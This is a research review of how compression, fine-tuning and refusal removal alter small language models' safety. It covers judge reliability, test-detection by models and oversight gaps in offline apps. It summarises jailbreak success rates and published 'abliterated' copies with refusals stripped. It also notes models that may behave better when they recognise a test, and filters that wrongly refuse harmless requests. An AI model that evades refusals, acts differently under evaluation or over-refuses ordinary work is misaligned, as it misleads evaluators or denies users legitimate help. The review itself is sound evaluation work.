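A model's safety results are only a rough guide to how its compressed and fine-tuned copies will behave. Most 4-bit copies tested so far refuse harmful requests about as often as the original, but some refuse much less often while doing just as well on ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals or make a model less truthful, and some people remove refusals on purpose.

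Developers usually test a model with its weights at 16 bits, while phones mostly run 4-bit files. Kaya points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) that someone other than the developer often makes these files with a single command and checks only whether the copy is still capable. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary argue in *SAFESHIELD* (2026) that running models locally leaves safety largely to app makers. App makers therefore need to know whether the developer's results apply to the file they ship.

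### How rounding changes an answer

At 4 bits, each weight can take only sixteen values, so compression changes almost every weight slightly. These errors alter the probability of each next word. Refusals are sensitive to this because they depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. If a model is almost equally likely to begin with an apology or an answer, a tiny change can switch which one it produces, and the rest of the reply is usually consistent with that opening.

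*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for this effect in models that judge which of two answers is better. The margin is the difference between the two answers' scores, and σ is the typical amount by which quantisation changes it:

chance that the decision flips = Φ(−|margin| ÷ σ)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. A decision with a margin of 0.5σ has a 31% chance of flipping, and one with a margin of 3σ has about a 0.1% chance. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 89% of the flips came from decisions with margins below 2σ. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a similar pattern. For one model, the original version was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the compressed copy.

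Compression can change a model's individual decisions while barely changing its average accuracy. In *The Vulnerability Window*, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B used as a judge differed from the original on 6.37% of decisions. Its accuracy rose by only 0.07 points because 96 decisions became right and 94 became wrong.

Refusals may not balance out like this. If a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, 98 replies could change from refusal to compliance and only two could change the other way. How many of the 98 refusals change depends on how close the model was to complying.

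### Studies that found large losses

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six models with the originals or the most precise versions available. The models had 1 to 7 billion parameters. In nine copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by more than 10 points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 2 points or improved. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The table shows some of the worst results.

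| Model | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 points | −61.8 points |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 points | −15.9 points |

The quality score measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Rounding a model's weights should not make its answers much better, so the 8-point gains probably come from a change in style. The size of the refusal losses is also uncertain. When an AI judge identified the refusals, the largest loss was 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Even these smaller losses would make the original model's test results useless to someone running the compressed copy.

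Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that all four compression methods they tried made Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B less safe. The original attack success rates were 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. After compression to 4 bits using only harmless data, the rates were 16.9% to 42.4% for Llama and 17.9% to 39.4% for Gemma. Scores for conversation quality barely changed.

The effect of rounding is smaller than it appears from these figures. The researchers tested the AWQ copies under harsher conditions, in which the original Llama had a rate of 29.8%, so compression raised it by about 13 points, not 42. The other three methods combine rounding with fine-tuning, and their 8-bit copies did almost as badly as their 4-bit ones. With one of these methods, Llama's rate was 15.1% at 8 bits and 16.9% at 4 bits. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit copy should have been much safer,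 so most of this damage probably came from the fine-tuning.

No compression method is safest for every model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. QUIK left Llama's share of safe answers unchanged at about 93%, while AWQ reduced it to 89.5%. On Mistral, QUIK reduced the share from 84.8% to 76.4%, while AWQ reduced it only to 83.1%. Compression to 2 bits did more damage. Human reviewers rated 13.5% of answers from one 2-bit copy of Llama unsafe, up from 7.4% for the original.

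### Studies that found little change

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from about 322,000 responses. They tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. The 4-bit version had the same or a lower attack success rate for seven of the nine. The clearest exception was SmolLM3 3B, already the weakest model, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

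They found a larger problem with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the highest temperature, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, although average attack success changed only modestly. A developer who tests one answer per request at temperature zero could miss this instability.

Some of Kadadekar's results are also reassuring. Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit setting for GGUF files, never changed the refusal rate scored by the judge by more than 3 points, although one of the six copies failed Kadadekar's wider checks. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) reported that harmful compliance rose by an average of 2.6 points at 4 bits across eight models under 2 billion parameters.

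### Why the results differ

Kaya's experiment best explains the disagreement. It compared compressed copies of Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B with the 16-bit originals. One test started each reply with compliant text and checked whether the model continued, and another used jailbreaks. The default 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 complied more often than the original in the first test, and Llama's complied less often in the second. Qwen3 showed no significant change in either test.

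Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect, replacing the real rounding errors with random ones in one copy and reversing the direction of every error in another. The table gives the change in compliance for the two affected models.

| Copy | Qwen2.5 3B, compliant opening | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 points | −1.3 points |
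| Default 4-bit | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| 4-bit with AWQ | +4.8 points | +1.0 points |
| 4-bit with Q4_K_M | −1.2 points | +2.5 points |
| Random errors, average of six copies | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Real errors reversed | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |

The random errors had almost no effect on average, and the reversed errors seemed to push each model the other way, though neither result was statistically significant on its own. So the direction of the change depends on the particular rounding errors and not just on their size. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently, so studies that test different copies can disagree without either being wrong. This could also be why AWQ looks harmless in one study and disastrous in another, since a method's rounding errors also depend on the model, the settings and any sample text.

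The experiment covers only three models, and six random copies give a rough average. The size of the Qwen change is also uncertain. The estimate from human labels is 19.4 points, with a plausible range from 6 to 33.

Llama's lower compliance does not mean that compression made it safer, because the 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. An ordinary quality check would not have revealed the change. When the compression errors were scaled to half their real size, the copy predicted text almost as well as the original but was already 5.8 points less compliant.

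The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Prasad and Pal stress the seven models that held up, while Kadadekar stresses the nine copies that refused less often without losing quality. Both can be right, but an app maker who ships one particular copy cannot rely on the average result.

The same model file can behave differently under different settings, such as whether the program running it compresses the KV cache, the working data a model keeps during a conversation. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this compression on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its ability to predict text hardly changed. They found no level of compression that was safe for every model.

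### Files trained for low precision

Google DeepMind trained its own compressed versions of Gemma 4 to run at low precision but has published no safety results for them. This kind of training might preserve refusals better than rounding the finished weights, but Kaya's study did not cover such training.

The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who used an older version of the technique on Llama 2 7B. With harmless training data, the success rate of attacks on the model rose from 0.3% to 16.9% at 4 bits. That result may not apply to Gemma 4, because Google DeepMind could have included safety examples in the extra training.

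Gemma 4 E2B's phone format, at just under 3 bits per parameter, is also more compressed than most of the copies in these studies. *QuantiBias* (2026) tested whether compressed models endorse stereotypes and found the clearest increases in a Qwen copy at 2.79 bits, a Gemma copy at 2.22 bits and a 1-bit model. Google DeepMind could check fairly easily whether its training avoids this problem, since it already has the files and a set of safety tests.

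### What fine-tuning on ordinary material costs

People usually fine-tune a small model to teach it more about a subject. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) measured the side effects of training three models on healthcare, law or finance. The training material included medical exam questions, court cases, contracts and financial news.

The study consisted of 216 training runs. It repeated each combination of model, subject and training method three times, with and without misleading statements and other distortions in the data. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on undistorted data. Truthfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, where higher is better. The other measure is the share of 200 harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

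| Model | Measure | Original | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Truthfulness | 53.1% | 46.2% | 52.3% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Truthfulness | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Truthfulness | 37.4% | 36.7% | 37.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Not refused | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

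Fine-tuning on healthcare data did the most damage. It made Gemma less truthful, and the share of harmful requests Gemma failed to refuse rose almost eightfold, though from a very low starting point. Fine-tuning on legal data had little effect on Gemma and made Llama slightly more truthful. TinyLlama refused no harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall. The distorted training data made no consistent difference.

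The study provides little evidence about bias because it used only 100 BBQ questions. That gives a margin of error of about 10 points, and every change was smaller than that. The study also used harmful requests without jailbreaks and counted refusals by searching for set phrases. An earlier version reported that Llama's failure rate rose to 70% after legal training, but the search had missed refusals that contained curly apostrophes. The corrected rate is 10.2%.

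Paramkusham also tried three ways of protecting the models' refusals, but none worked for both Gemma and Llama. Mixing conversations from a popular safety dataset into the training data raised the share of requests the models failed to refuse by 9.6 points on average, perhaps because most of the added examples were helpful answers rather than refusals. Results also varied widely by chance. Three Gemma models trained on finance with the same method, differing only in their random starting point, failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of the requests. An app maker therefore has to test the finished model, since a good result from another model trained the same way is weak evidence that this one is safe.

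New material in the training data seems to affect safety more than the fine-tuning process itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained models on answers the models had generated themselves. Safety fell only slightly, much less than after training on new answers.

Many app makers fine-tune a model and then compress it. Paramkusham tested the fine-tuned models at 16 bits, so the study does not show whether the losses from fine-tuning and compression add up.

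### Copies with their refusals removed

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, and many people publish the modified models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" copies on Hugging Face, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Kharinaev and colleagues tested one such copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Human reviewers rated 37.0% of its answers unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. Yet both versions scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so such a test can fail to detect the loss of refusals.

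No developer appears to have published test results for these public copies. OpenAI came closest with its worst-case study of gpt-oss, but it tested a version it had altered itself.

### Model cards that describe another model

Someone who uploads a copy of a model can reuse the original's model card. The Hugging Face page AEDXX/Born reproduces Google DeepMind's card for Gemma 4 12B, including the statements about rigorous safety evaluations and "minimal policy violations". The page lists Google DeepMind as the author and has no explanation of what, if anything, the uploader changed.

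Google's statements about its model still apply to the copy if the files are identical, but they describe a different model if the uploader fine-tuned the copy or removed its refusals. The page doesn't show which is the case. The sample code copied from Google's card downloads Google's model, so someone who used it to check the copy would test the original by mistake.

Only 11 people or programs downloaded this copy in a month, so it probably does little harm. But a popular copy could have the same problem, which is why the proposed safety card forbids copying the original's card word for word.

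### Which changes call for which tests

The studies above suggest roughly the following tests for someone who publishes a copy or puts one in an app.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Same files under a new name | None, if a checksum confirms that the files are identical |
| 8-bit copy | A short comparison of refusals with the original |
| 4-bit copy, or a switch to another 4-bit method | Harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests, on both the original and the copy |
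| Copy below about 3 bits | The same tests, plus bias and factual accuracy |
| Compressed working data or a higher temperature | Harmful requests again, with several answers to each at higher temperatures |
| Fine-tuning or merging | All the tests for a 4-bit copy, plus truthfulness and bias; privacy too if the training data is private |
| Removal of refusals | Dangerous abilities; the original's refusal results no longer apply |

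The 8-bit test can be short because Kaya found no significant change in any 8-bit copy after correcting for the number of comparisons. A merged model needs as much testing as a fine-tuned one. When Paramkusham combined the same trained components in two ways, one method increased the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse by 9.1 percentage points and the other by 1.3.

An app maker who makes several changes to a model can save work by testing the finished file. The company building a homework helper, for example, could fine-tune and compress its model, then give the same requests to that file and to the original. The company should use the same temperature and memory settings as the app.

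The number of requests matters as well. When two versions answer the same requests, the margin of error for the difference between them is roughly

2 × √(share of requests with a changed result ÷ number of requests)

In Kaya's first test, about 18% of requests got a different result from the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 than from the original. At that rate, a test with 100 requests would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points, too wide to detect the 6.2-point rise that Kaya found. With 1,800 requests, the margin would be about 2 points.

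## How reliable are safety measurements on very small models?

Safety tests can reliably distinguish a very small model that refuses most harmful requests from one that refuses almost none. They are much less reliable for small differences, such as whether a 4-bit copy is a few points less safe than the original. Automatic judges make many mistakes on answers from models under about 2 billion parameters, and compressing the model can change the judges' error rates.

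Abbas and colleagues studied this problem in eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and three sizes of SmolLM2. They ran every model on the same questions at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. Then they changed only how they measured the results.

### How a judge's mistakes can look like a change in the model

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a program that detects refusals. Its sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it detects. Its specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unmarked. The refusal rate it reports is

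measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, and a refusal detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The measured refusal rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 66%. After compression, the model still refuses 80% of the requests but phrases its refusals differently, so the detector's sensitivity falls to 70% and the measured rate falls to 58%. Compression seems to have lowered the refusal rate by 8 percentage points, although only the phrasing changed.

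A detector distorts the comparison less if its error rates are the same for both versions. If its sensitivity were 80% and its specificity 90% on both, a real fall of 10 percentage points would be measured as a fall of 7. The tester would underestimate the change but get its direction right.

Testers can correct for known error rates by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

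*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both error rates estimated from human-labelled answers. In the example, the correction gives 80% for both versions. But if a tester measured the detector's sensitivity only on the original model and reused it for the compressed copy, the corrected figure for the copy would be 69%, and the false drop would grow from 8 points to 11.

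*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also works badly with a weak judge. If a judge has a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 50%, the correction divides by only 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

### Checking the judges against people

Abbas and colleagues had two people label 100 answers, 90 of them to harmful requests. The table compares those labels with the judgments of several automatic judges, including the guard models WildGuard and Llama Guard. WildGuard judged only 86 of the 90 answers to harmful requests.

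| Judge | Looks for | Found | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common keyword detector | Refusals | 15 of 45 (33.3%) | 7 |
| Corrected keyword detector | Refusals | 36 of 45 (80.0%) | 9 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | Refusals | 40 of 42 (95.2%) | 8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | Harmful answers | 16 of 28 (57.1%) | 17 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | Harmful answers | 22 of 27 (81.5%) | 6 |

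The common refusal detector searches the first 200 characters of an answer for 30 phrases such as "I cannot". It missed refusals with curly apostrophes and refusals that came after a long introduction. The apostrophe fault had also inflated Paramkusham's early results for Llama. The corrected version detects both kinds of refusal.

The 33.3% figure understates how well the common detector usually performs, because the researchers already knew about the two faults and deliberately included 20 answers that showed them. The detector found 60.0% of the other refusals. Across all the answers to harmful requests, it marked 91% as many refusals as the corrected version did.

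As a judge, Llama Guard 3 1B missed 12 of the 28 harmful answers, and more than half of the answers it flagged were harmless. It probably does better on ordinary answers, because the sample contained many on which the automatic judges disagreed. Still, WildGuard did much better on nearly the same sample. Llama Guard 3 1B is small enough to run beside the model on a phone or laptop, but a tester can run WildGuard on a larger computer.

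The refusal rate measured by the corrected keyword detector fell by an average of 4.7 points when the eight models were compressed to 4 bits. Using the human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that only 2.6 points of this drop came from harmful compliance, while 1.0 point came from answers that neither refused nor caused harm and 1.1 points from refusals that the detector missed. Counting every lost refusal as a harmful answer would therefore have nearly doubled the estimated increase in harmful compliance. In the Gemma study, counting non-refusals this way overstated attack success by a factor of two to three.

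The average also hides large differences between models. At 4 bits, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose by 18.5 points for SmolLM2 1.7B but by only 0.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B. Refusals of harmless requests barely changed on average, but they rose by 22.4 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

The published margin for the estimated 2.6-point rise in harmful answers, 1.7 to 3.5 points, is too narrow. It was calculated on the assumption that answers with the same automatic verdicts are equally likely to be harmful before and after compression to 4 bits. If that likelihood were 2.6 points lower after compression, the rise would disappear, and if it were 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. The researchers had only 51 human-labelled answers to test the assumption, and these were compatible with anything from a 23-point drop to a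 31-point increase in that likelihood.

The labels are imperfect too. The two annotators had an agreement score of 0.38 before discussing their differences, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. 4-bit models refused less on average according to all the automatic judges, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is a rough estimate.

Keyword detectors can also miss a real effect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) made 140 comparisons to test whether different introductions to harmful requests changed how often models complied. A keyword detector found one significant change, and an AI judge found 21.

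### Incoherent answers

Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a refusal list, so nonsense from a very small model can count as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate harmful requests into languages with little training data. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% according to an AI judge that checked whether answers were specific and convincing. One model merely translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 answers. The models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this problem is not limited to the smallest models.

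Repetition causes a similar problem, because repetitive answers can pass a check that uses predictability to filter out bad text. Fluent text is usually predictable, but repetitive text is even more predictable, so Dolly, the most repetitive model Wang and colleagues tested, did very well on this measure.

Even judges that are better than keyword lists often misclassify answers to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels. On an even mix of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Wang and colleagues used one of these four judges, a classifier, to score their 59 small models.

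Schwinn and colleagues had people label only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals that a judge would usually get right. Their result is a warning about doubtful cases, which very small models seem to produce often, but it doesn't mean that Wang and colleagues' results are random.

Using several judges only partly solves the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. They suggest multiplying an attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. If the measured rate is 60% and half the judge's warnings are correct, the adjusted rate is 30%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers the judge missed.

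Testers also need to decide whether a useless answer counts as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions would fail in practice. That suits a test of whether a model encourages self-harm, but it would exaggerate how much help a model gives with cyberattacks.

### Scores close to guessing

Multiple-choice tests need no judge, but many very small models score little better than chance on them. Their scores can then reflect the layout of the question more than any knowledge.

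Abbas and colleagues showed this with HaluEval, a test in which a model chooses between a correct answer and an invented one. Testers commonly score it either by measuring the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, or by listing the answers as A and B and checking which letter it chooses. The table shows the effect of 4-bit compression on SmolLM2 1.7B, using the same questions each time.

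| Scoring method | Change in accuracy at 4 bits |
|---|---|
| Each answer alone, average probability | +9.8 points |
| Each answer alone, total probability | +0.8 points |
| Letters, correct answer always first | −13.6 points |
| Letters, averaged over both orders | −7.3 points |

A researcher could use the same model to report that compression reduces hallucination, increases it or makes no clear difference. The differences of +9.8 and −13.6 are statistically significant, but the +0.8 is not.

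The letter format partly measures a model's preference for one answer position. SmolLM2 135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. When the researchers scored each answer alone, the model got 47.6%, about what guessing would produce. Compression made some of the eight models choose the first option more often and the rest less often.

TruthfulQA has the same weakness because its single-answer version lists the correct answer first unless the tester reorders the options. Scoring each answer alone showed no significant effect of compression, but the letter format produced 10 apparent effects in 32 tests. The format also affects bias scores. On ambiguous BBQ questions, Llama 3.2 1B correctly chose "unknown" 0.6% of the time under one format and 47.8% under the other.

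Averaging over every possible order of the answers did not make the two formats agree, so answer position does not fully explain the disagreement. For models this small, Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring each answer alone and trusting an effect only if it appears under more than one way of calculating the probability.

Calibration measurements can mislead in the same way. The study's largest increase in calibration error was 15.4 points, for SmolLM2 135M compressed to 4 bits and tested on yes-or-no questions. But the model could barely distinguish correct from incorrect answers on these questions at either precision. Compression had reduced its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, while "yes" was correct for 62% of the questions. After the researchers adjusted for this shift, compression lowered the model's calibration error by 3.1 points.

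A very low initial refusal rate can hide the damage compression does to refusals. SmolLM2 135M refused only 4.8% of harmful requests before compression, so its refusal rate could not fall by more than 4.8 percentage points. A small drop in this model is not evidence that compression is safe for other models.

### Answers that depend on the other questions

Testers often give a model several questions at once to save time. This changed the answers with the 8-bit method that Abbas and colleagues tested. When SmolLM2 1.7B answered 520 harmful requests in two different orders, 4% of its answers were identical both times at 8 bits, compared with 92% at 16 bits. The result switched between refusal and non-refusal for 35 requests at 8 bits and for one at 16 bits.

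The 8-bit method rounds both the model's stored weights and the numbers it calculates while answering. This rounding can turn tiny differences in calculation into different words. Going from 16 to 8 bits raised the overall refusal rate by similar amounts in the two orders (9.2 and 10.0 points), but results for individual requests were not stable. The 4-bit method rounds only the weights and did not have this problem. A phone usually handles one request at a time, so the simplest precaution is to test the model with one request at a time.

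The study did not cover AWQ, GPTQ or GGUF files, which are common in practice, or any models above 1.7 billion parameters. Some of these problems may well shrink as models improve.

### Do small models recognise tests less often?

A model that recognises a safety test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Very small models seem to recognise tests less reliably than larger ones, but the link with size is weak, and very small models may still react to a test's format.

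In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues looked for signs that models distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate the two using the internal calculations of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The probes worked better on larger models. The researchers described this growth in signal strength as a power law, in which multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor multiplies the signal by another fixed factor.

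They left Qwen out of the main analysis because its models did not follow this pattern, and tested only two sizes of some other models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found no steady growth. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test. In the table, guessing would give 0.5 for the internal signal and 50% for the answers.

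| Model | Internal signal (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest internal signal of the 11 models but did no better than guessing when asked. Only 60% of its answers were usable. Finding information inside a model with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model can act on it.

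Nayan and colleagues tested whether 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters could tell test conversations from real ones. Models with up to 2 billion parameters performed close to chance. AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17. The best model reached 0.714, below the human score of 0.819.

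When small models recognize a test, they do so mostly from its layout. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked models to explain why a prompt was a test. Over 90% of the reasons from models under 5 billion parameters concerned surface features, such as multiple-choice options or artificial names. Reasoning about the tester's purpose became noticeable only near 12 billion parameters. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but experiments with layout support the same conclusion. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that probes of an 8-billion-parameter model may also mainly detect layout.

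A good safety result from a 1-billion-parameter model is unlikely to come from the model deliberately behaving well for the test. But a few extra words in the prompt can change the result. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Since both additions lowered compliance, the cause can't simply be that models behave better when they detect a test. Testers can reduce the problem by writing requests as users would and trying more than one wording.

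### What a clean result can show

Suppose a small model gives no harmful answers to 520 requests, the number in the AdvBench set that Abbas and colleagues used. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 0.58% (3 divided by 520).

That limit assumes 520 independent requests and a perfect judge. AdvBench contains near-duplicates, which is why Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50. If the full set gave only as much information as 300 independent requests, the limit would be 1%. A judge that misses harmful answers raises it too:

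upper limit = 3 ÷ (number of requests × sensitivity)

With the 57.1% sensitivity of Llama Guard 3 1B, the limit for 520 independent requests is also about 1%.

Tests that take one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a user could get by asking again. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain requests to it once each. They then asked for 100 answers to each request, at the default temperature of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. An AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and one researcher's informal reading found at least one for about 42%. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

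A clean result applies only to the kind of request tested. In Yi and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 3B did badly under jailbreaks, and another thousand questions without jailbreaks would not have revealed how badly.

### A short protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for testing a very small model:

1. Run the exact file and settings that people will use, one request at a time. If the file is a compressed or fine-tuned copy, run the original on the same requests.
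2. Ask harmless questions on the same subjects and in the same languages, to check that the model understands them.
3. Use at least 500 distinct harmful requests in ordinary wording. Test jailbreaks separately and report their results separately.
4. Collect about ten answers to each request at the temperature the app uses. Report the share of answers that were harmful and the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.
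5. Sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and nonsense. A judge with 7 billion parameters or more is a better choice than a small guard model or a list of keywords.
6. Have two people label a random sample from each version, plus the answers whose result changed. For SmolLM2 1.7B, the result changed for about 146 of 520 requests at 4 bits. One person could read both versions of those answers in about five hours, at a minute each.
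7. In multiple-choice tests, report the score that guessing would produce, vary the order of the answers and use more than one scoring method.
8. Publish the number of requests, the judge's error rates for each version and the upper limit if there were no failures. Keep the raw answers so that someone with a better judge can score them again.

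## What goes unchecked when the model runs on a device?

When an app runs a small model offline, usually only the user sees the answers, so no company can spot a pattern of failures across users. Nothing screens requests unless the app maker adds a filter, and a fault stays on each phone until an update arrives. Apple and Google offer built-in phone models with filters, but those filters don't cover open-weight models that app makers ship in their own apps.

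### One request, hosted and offline

Suppose a 15-year-old using a homework helper asks how to get through a school week without eating. On a hosted service, one classifier may screen the message before it reaches the model, and another may check the reply before the student sees it. The company can log the message and the reply, and notice if the same account keeps returning to the subject. If many users get bad replies to such questions, the company can change the model or the filters for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

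Not every hosted service does all of this. In an offline app with an open-weight model, only the model's reply is certain to happen.

| Step | What the offline app lacks | What the app maker can add | Who would learn of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the request | The provider's input filter | A small classifier or guard model on the phone | Probably nobody |
| The model's reply | Nothing, but the copy may differ from the one the developer tested | Safety instructions, and tests before release | The user, if they recognise a bad answer |
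| Screening the reply | The provider's output filter | A guard model that checks the reply before the user sees it | The user, on the same condition |
| Logging | A central record | A log on the phone that the user can choose to share | The app maker, if the user shares it |
| Account action | An account to warn or suspend | A sign-in or age check, which may need a connection | A parent or teacher, if the app has a way to alert them |
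| Later correction | A way to replace every copy at once | An app update with a new model file | People who install the update |

Most of the last column depends on the user, who often can't judge the model's answers well. For example, someone who is confidently given the wrong dose for a painkiller has no reason to report it.

### The same model with and without filters

In July 2026, Google introduced Gemma 4 E2B for TPU, a version of its small open model that runs on the AI processor in Pixel 10 phones. Its demonstrations included offline chat, answers to questions about photos, and lecture transcription. In the announcement, Google promises "absolute offline privacy" but mentions no safety test or filter.

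Gemma 4 E2B also reaches phones as the basis of Gemini Nano 4 Fast, one of two new versions of Google's built-in phone model (9to5Google, *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, 2026). Apps use Gemini Nano through AICore, a part of Android that runs the model for them. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, explain that AICore checks both the request and the result against safety filters. Google's *Gemini Nano* says that AICore also handles model updates, so Google can replace a faulty version without waiting for each app maker.

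Two apps on one phone could therefore use closely related models, one with filters and managed updates and the other with neither. Chou and Chang (2026) tell developers in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that code written for Gemma 4 will work on Gemini Nano 4 devices, so an app maker who wants the filters may be able to get them fairly easily. But Zhang and Couque don't report how much harmful content the filters stop. AICore also keeps no record of requests or results, so Google probably won't find out if a harmful answer gets through.

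Apple has a similar system for its built-in model. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (Apple, 2025) explains that the filters cover the app's instructions, the user's request, the model's calls to tools and its output. It also says that app makers remain responsible for their own apps and should keep a set of test prompts to rerun whenever Apple updates the model.

That advice matters because an update can break an app without warning. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports that requests began to trigger Apple's filters around the release of iOS 26.5, after working for weeks. The developer found out from users' complaints. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, another developer describes a snooker app that couldn't answer a question about the player Judd Trump, perhaps because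 the filter reacted to his surname.

These are single reports, though they fit the audit of Apple's model, which refused to summarise nearly one in five harmless texts. They also suggest that app makers hear mostly about blocked requests, because users complain about those but may not notice a plausible false answer.

### What the platforms require

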